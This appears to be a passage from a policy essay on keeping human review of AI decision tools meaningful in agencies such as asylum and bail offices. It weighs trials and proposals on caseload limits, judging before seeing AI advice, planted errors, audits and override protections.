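If staff would work with the tool, the agency must then show by experiment that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing members of the public first, which is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency publishes the results, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), from an American task force, also treats oversight capacity as something to weigh before adopting a tool.

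The Home Office's pilot of its interview summariser would have failed Green's test, because caseworkers never saw the faulty summaries.

### Replies to Green

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many wrong scores, and in the later Dane County results, a judge demanded unnecessary bail less often than the tool would have.

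A tool can also improve decisions even if staff oversee it badly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in medical diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% without AI and 82–85% with it, while the AI alone scored 87%. The AI helped the clinicians considerably, even though they did not measurably improve on its results. If the law requires a human decision, an agency might reasonably adopt such a tool, and Green's requirement that staff be able to oversee it could block that improvement.

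Officials working without AI tools have never had to pass a test like this. If an agency rejects a tool, its claimants still face the same hurried caseworker. Green answers that an agency that rejects one tool can still pursue other reforms, but those cost money too.

Good test results may also not last. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He also argues that productivity targets make this reliance rational. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring staff once a tool is in use. Spatola wants them to check whether careful review is realistic under time pressure, because testing only in quiet conditions would miss the problem.

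An agency that accepts the burden of proof must still decide which working conditions to test. Of the seven proposals below, only recording a first judgement and choosing where people get advice are supported by randomised trials. The evidence for caseload limits is indirect, and the other four proposals rest mainly on argument.

### Caseload limits and a right to refuse cases

An enforceable caseload limit gives reviewers more time for each file and stops managers from taking that time back. Suppose a reviewer has 1,600 hours a year and 1,600 files, or an hour for each. A limit of 1,200 files would allow 80 minutes each, but the office would need a third more reviewers to keep up. If it can't hire them, claimants will wait longer.

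The best evidence that more time helps comes from the patent research, in which having two more hours per application was associated with better decisions on difficult drug patents. Nobody has tested whether a caseload limit makes people catch more of a machine's errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study left most of their paid time unused, so reviewers who are given more time may not spend it checking.

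Managers can get round a caseload limit by changing how they count cases. If a complex asylum claim and a simple one each count as one case, a manager can stay within the limit while giving a reviewer only complex claims. Weighting cases by difficulty helps, but it gives managers a reason to label hard cases as easy.

A right to refuse cases lets the person doing the work enforce the caseload limit. The right does little if they can lose their job for refusing, or if a court can order them to continue, as happened to San Francisco's public defender. The office also needs someone else to take the case. Otherwise a refusal moves the harm from the reviewer's current claimants to the next one in the queue.

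### A first judgement before the tool's answer

People in a hurry tend to keep the first answer they have. An agency could therefore have its software hide the tool's output until the official has saved their own judgement, which they could revise after seeing the output.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In some rounds, its suggestion appeared immediately. In others, people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

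When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. The table compares these results with two newer trials. The meal figures combine the three forcing designs and are based on whether people picked out the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown first | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals: correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
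| Teaching: correct when the AI was wrong | – | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Teaching: correct when the AI was right | – | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Diagnosis: average score | 75% | 85% | 82% |

For the meals, a gain of 19 percentage points on wrong advice produced almost no gain overall. The averages imply that people did about five points worse when the AI was right, which was three times as often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism, that forcing designs also reduce reliance on correct advice. A design improves accuracy only if

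gain when the tool is wrong × e > loss when the tool is right × (1 − e)

where e is the tool's error rate. On these figures, the meal designs would pay only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading AI advice attributed the pupil's silence to a lack of interest. The 72 trainees who judged first copied both the plan and the reason from misleading advice in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the 76 who saw the advice first.

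When the advice was right, Yan's trainees were only one percentage point less accurate if they judged before seeing it, a difference that could easily be chance. If that is the true loss, judging first would improve accuracy with any tool that is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But by a rough calculation the loss could be as large as 12 points, and judging first would then help only if the tool were wrong over 40% of the time. Yan made half of the advice misleading, far more than an agency should tolerate, so the trial's large benefit would shrink in practice.

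*From Tool to Teammate*, by contrast, found that clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, although the difference in overall scores could be due to chance. The AI did better than the unaided clinicians, so starting from its answer probably helped them.

The extra time can be large. Participants in the meal experiment averaged about 35 seconds per question, so a 30-second wait adds a lot. If asylum caseworkers had to review the whole transcript before opening the summary, the summariser's 23-minute saving would disappear. It would take less time for the interviewer to list the most important facts straight after the interview. If our claimant's brother is on that list but not in the summary, the omission is easy to see. The published trials have not tested this idea.

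Officials who must record a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation can evade the rule by entering "refuse" every time and then waiting for the tool. Managers could spot someone whose first answers never vary, but not someone who guesses plausibly. An official who sincerely records a mistaken judgement may also take the tool's agreement as proof that it was right. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage advice more when it matched their own judgement.

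Other changes to the screen have helped people resist bad advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which giving only part of an explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a diagram and correcting spelling and grammar, which are very different from deciding an asylum claim.

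*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested 438 clinicians and 516 other people on mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, a change that takes no extra time.

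### Written reasons for agreeing

Many agencies ask officials for a reason only when they depart from the tool's recommendation. That makes agreement the quickest way to finish a file, as it was in Polish job centres. Requiring a reason for agreement as well removes this advantage and gives the claimant a stated reason to challenge.

No trial has shown that this makes officials more accurate. Green lists even the common requirement to give written reasons for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Yan's trial gives some cause for doubt. Trainees had to choose a reason every time, yet only 40.6% of the final reasons were right among those who saw misleading advice first, compared with 58.5% among those who judged first. The AI had supplied a plausible wrong reason along with the wrong plan, and many trainees accepted both.

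Most of the time spent writing reasons goes to routine cases. At five minutes each, reasons for 50 overrides take about four hours, while reasons for 950 agreements take 79. Staff who have to find that time will probably paste in standard wording or have a chatbot write the reasons. An agency could instead ask for one fact from the file that the tool's output doesn't mention, with its page number. A caseworker could still comply without thinking hard, but would have to open the file.

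### Planted errors

A manager can estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by mixing files with known mistakes into the normal work. If a reviewer finds 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. The manager must also include files known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds the effort of a check, measured as a share of the loss from a wrong decision. If the tool is wrong in 1% of files and the effort of a check is 3% of that loss, a rational reviewer stops checking. Planting errors in another 4% of files raises the chance to about 5%, so checking becomes worthwhile again. This works only if missing a planted error matters to the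 reviewer as much as missing a real one.

Researchers have used planted errors to measure doctors' reliance on AI, so the method works for measurement. People still disagree about whether planting errors routinely would improve decisions in courts or benefit agencies. Someone would have to write convincing files and spend time reviewing them, and the agency would have to intercept any altered file before it affected a real claimant.

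Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, for instance if they are all wrong dates, and managers who want a good score can plant obvious ones. An outside body could choose the errors instead, ideally copying ones that appeals have exposed. It should include omissions, since a reviewer who spots every wrong date may still not notice that a brother has been left out.

### Audits of agreements

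Planted errors only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of, but an audit can find others. The auditor takes a random sample of files in which the official agreed with the tool and decides them again without seeing either answer. In an office with a 95% agreement rate, most of the errors may be among the agreements, although managers usually have more reason to look at overrides.

If 5% of agreements are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about ten mistakes and give an estimate of the error rate accurate to within roughly three percentage points. But if each file takes 12 hours to decide, the audit takes 2,400 hours, or a year and a half of one caseworker's time. That may be feasible for a national agency but not for a small county.

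No study here compares offices that audit their agreements with offices that don't. The failed quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how easily such an audit can fail when an agency audits its own decisions. The agency can define errors narrowly, or let auditors see the original decision and look for reasons to defend it. Independent auditors would have less reason to do this. Two good auditors can still disagree about a difficult asylum claim, so having both decide some of the same files would show how much of the apparent error rate is just disagreement between auditors.

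### Overriding without a career cost

A right to override has little effect if using it harms an official's career prospects. An agency could stop counting overrides in performance reviews and protect officials who gave an honest reason for a decision that turned out badly. The Polish interviews and the change in Kentucky judges' decisions after the legislature backed leniency suggest that fear of blame affects how officials decide. But no trial has removed the harm to career prospects from overriding and measured the effect on the quality of decisions.

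An ordinary completion target can penalise overrides even if no one mentions them. If agreeing with the AI takes ten minutes and overriding it takes 40, an official who overrides ten times in a week spends an extra five hours on those files and finishes 30 fewer than a colleague who always agrees. To make the choice neutral, managers would have to credit the extra half hour for each override.

Protecting staff who override also protects those who override badly, which is a serious drawback when most bail judges' overrides made outcomes worse. Managers could audit a sample of overrides and judge them by whether they were right, not by their number. Staff would still have some reason to worry, because a manager who dislikes overrides can find another ground for refusing a promotion. Spatola's demand that override rights be "operationally meaningful" is sensible but hard to write into a rule.

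### Advice and review where they add information

A person adds most when they have information the tool doesn't. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) based an experiment on this idea, asking 1,083 people to decide whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E.

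All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them. Only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good. The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring type E, the best guess across all three jobs. A "complementary" algorithm left out the engineers and recommended rejecting type E, the best guess for the other two jobs. Its advice was wrong for type-E engineers, but participants could overrule it because they knew the job.

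| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, but silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Algorithm deciding alone | 76.0% |

Changing the advice for one personality type raised the share of correct decisions by more than five percentage points. Giving no advice on two types, which left people to decide for themselves, helped less. People and an algorithm together can therefore do better than either alone, but this is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles in which the combination did best in only 16. The participants, however, could see a chart of which applicants were good, and no agency has one for asylum claims. To design similar advice, an agency would have to learn what its caseworkers know and when they will ignore the software.

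Agencies can apply a similar idea to whole cases, sending some to people and leaving the rest to software. A reviewer with 100 hours for 1,000 files has six minutes for each. If software picks out the 200 most doubtful, the reviewer has 30 minutes for each of those. This helps if most of the errors are among the 200, but nobody will see the errors in the other 800. The software might rate an interview summary that omits the brother's arrest as clear and not flag it. As the queue grows, managers will also be tempted to call fewer files doubtful. Random audits of the unreviewed files would reveal both problems.

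### The case for restricting discretion

All these conditions take effort to maintain, and officials or managers can evade any of them. A government could conclude that routine human review is a poor use of skilled people. It could let software or a fixed rule decide the easy cases, make overrides harder where they tend to do damage, and use the hours saved to handle appeals.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and then saw an AI's answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they rejected the AI's answer in 104 of those. Their final diagnosis was right in 31.7% of the cases where they rejected the AI's answer, compared with 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases they got wrong, so these figures do not show exactly how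 much harm the rejections did. Still, overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed only 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

Kentucky greatly reduced detention by releasing people arrested for low-level offences without involving a judge. This freed them faster than any improvement in how judges reviewed their cases could have.

Appeals can also be a good way to focus reviewers' time on disputed cases. If an office that spends two hours reviewing each of 1,000 cases automates them all, it frees 2,000 hours. If there are 100 appeals, reviewers have 20 hours for each, enough to read the whole file and hear the claimant properly.

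For accuracy, the plan depends on who appeals. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. Suppose all 50 are wrongful refusals and every deserving appeal succeeds. Then

errors left = 50 × (1 − share of those people who appeal)

Reviewer D, whose overrides did more harm than good, left 60 errors, so dropping D's review is an improvement even if nobody appeals. Reviewer B, who was more careful, left 20. Appeals alone match B only if 60% of the wrongly refused people appeal. If 5% do, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal its PxDx refusals, 47 or 48 errors remain. People could also appeal after B's review, which would leave fewer than 20 errors.

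Green objects that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the knowledge or money to seek a review. An agency can reduce this problem by automating only decisions in the applicant's favour and having staff examine every proposed refusal. But mistaken approvals also cause harm, and the applicant will not appeal against them. In child protection, automatically closing a low-scoring report favours the parents but could leave a child in danger.

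When a minister publishes a rule and software applies it, the minister is plainly responsible for the rule. Critics of automation tend to overlook this advantage. Putting an official's signature on each result can hide the minister's responsibility, as in Green's Detroit example. But the person affected still needs someone who can explain and change the decision, which requires a properly staffed appeals office with authority over the software.

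The timing of a hearing matters as well as its quality. A claimant whose appeal gets twenty hours of attention is heard far more fully than one who faces a caseworker or judge who has already decided. But an appeal comes too late for the jailed defendant in the earlier example, who would plead guilty and go home long before anyone reached it. A short hearing with a lawyer before detention would help him more than a long one afterwards.

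Restricting discretion works best where the automatic decision helps the person, as when people accused of minor offences are released, or where an appeal is easy and quick enough to undo the harm. It is poorly suited to refusing asylum, because the decision depends on facts that only the claimant can supply, and someone has to ask about them. If an appeal judge is the first person to hear those facts, the claimant may already have waited two years.
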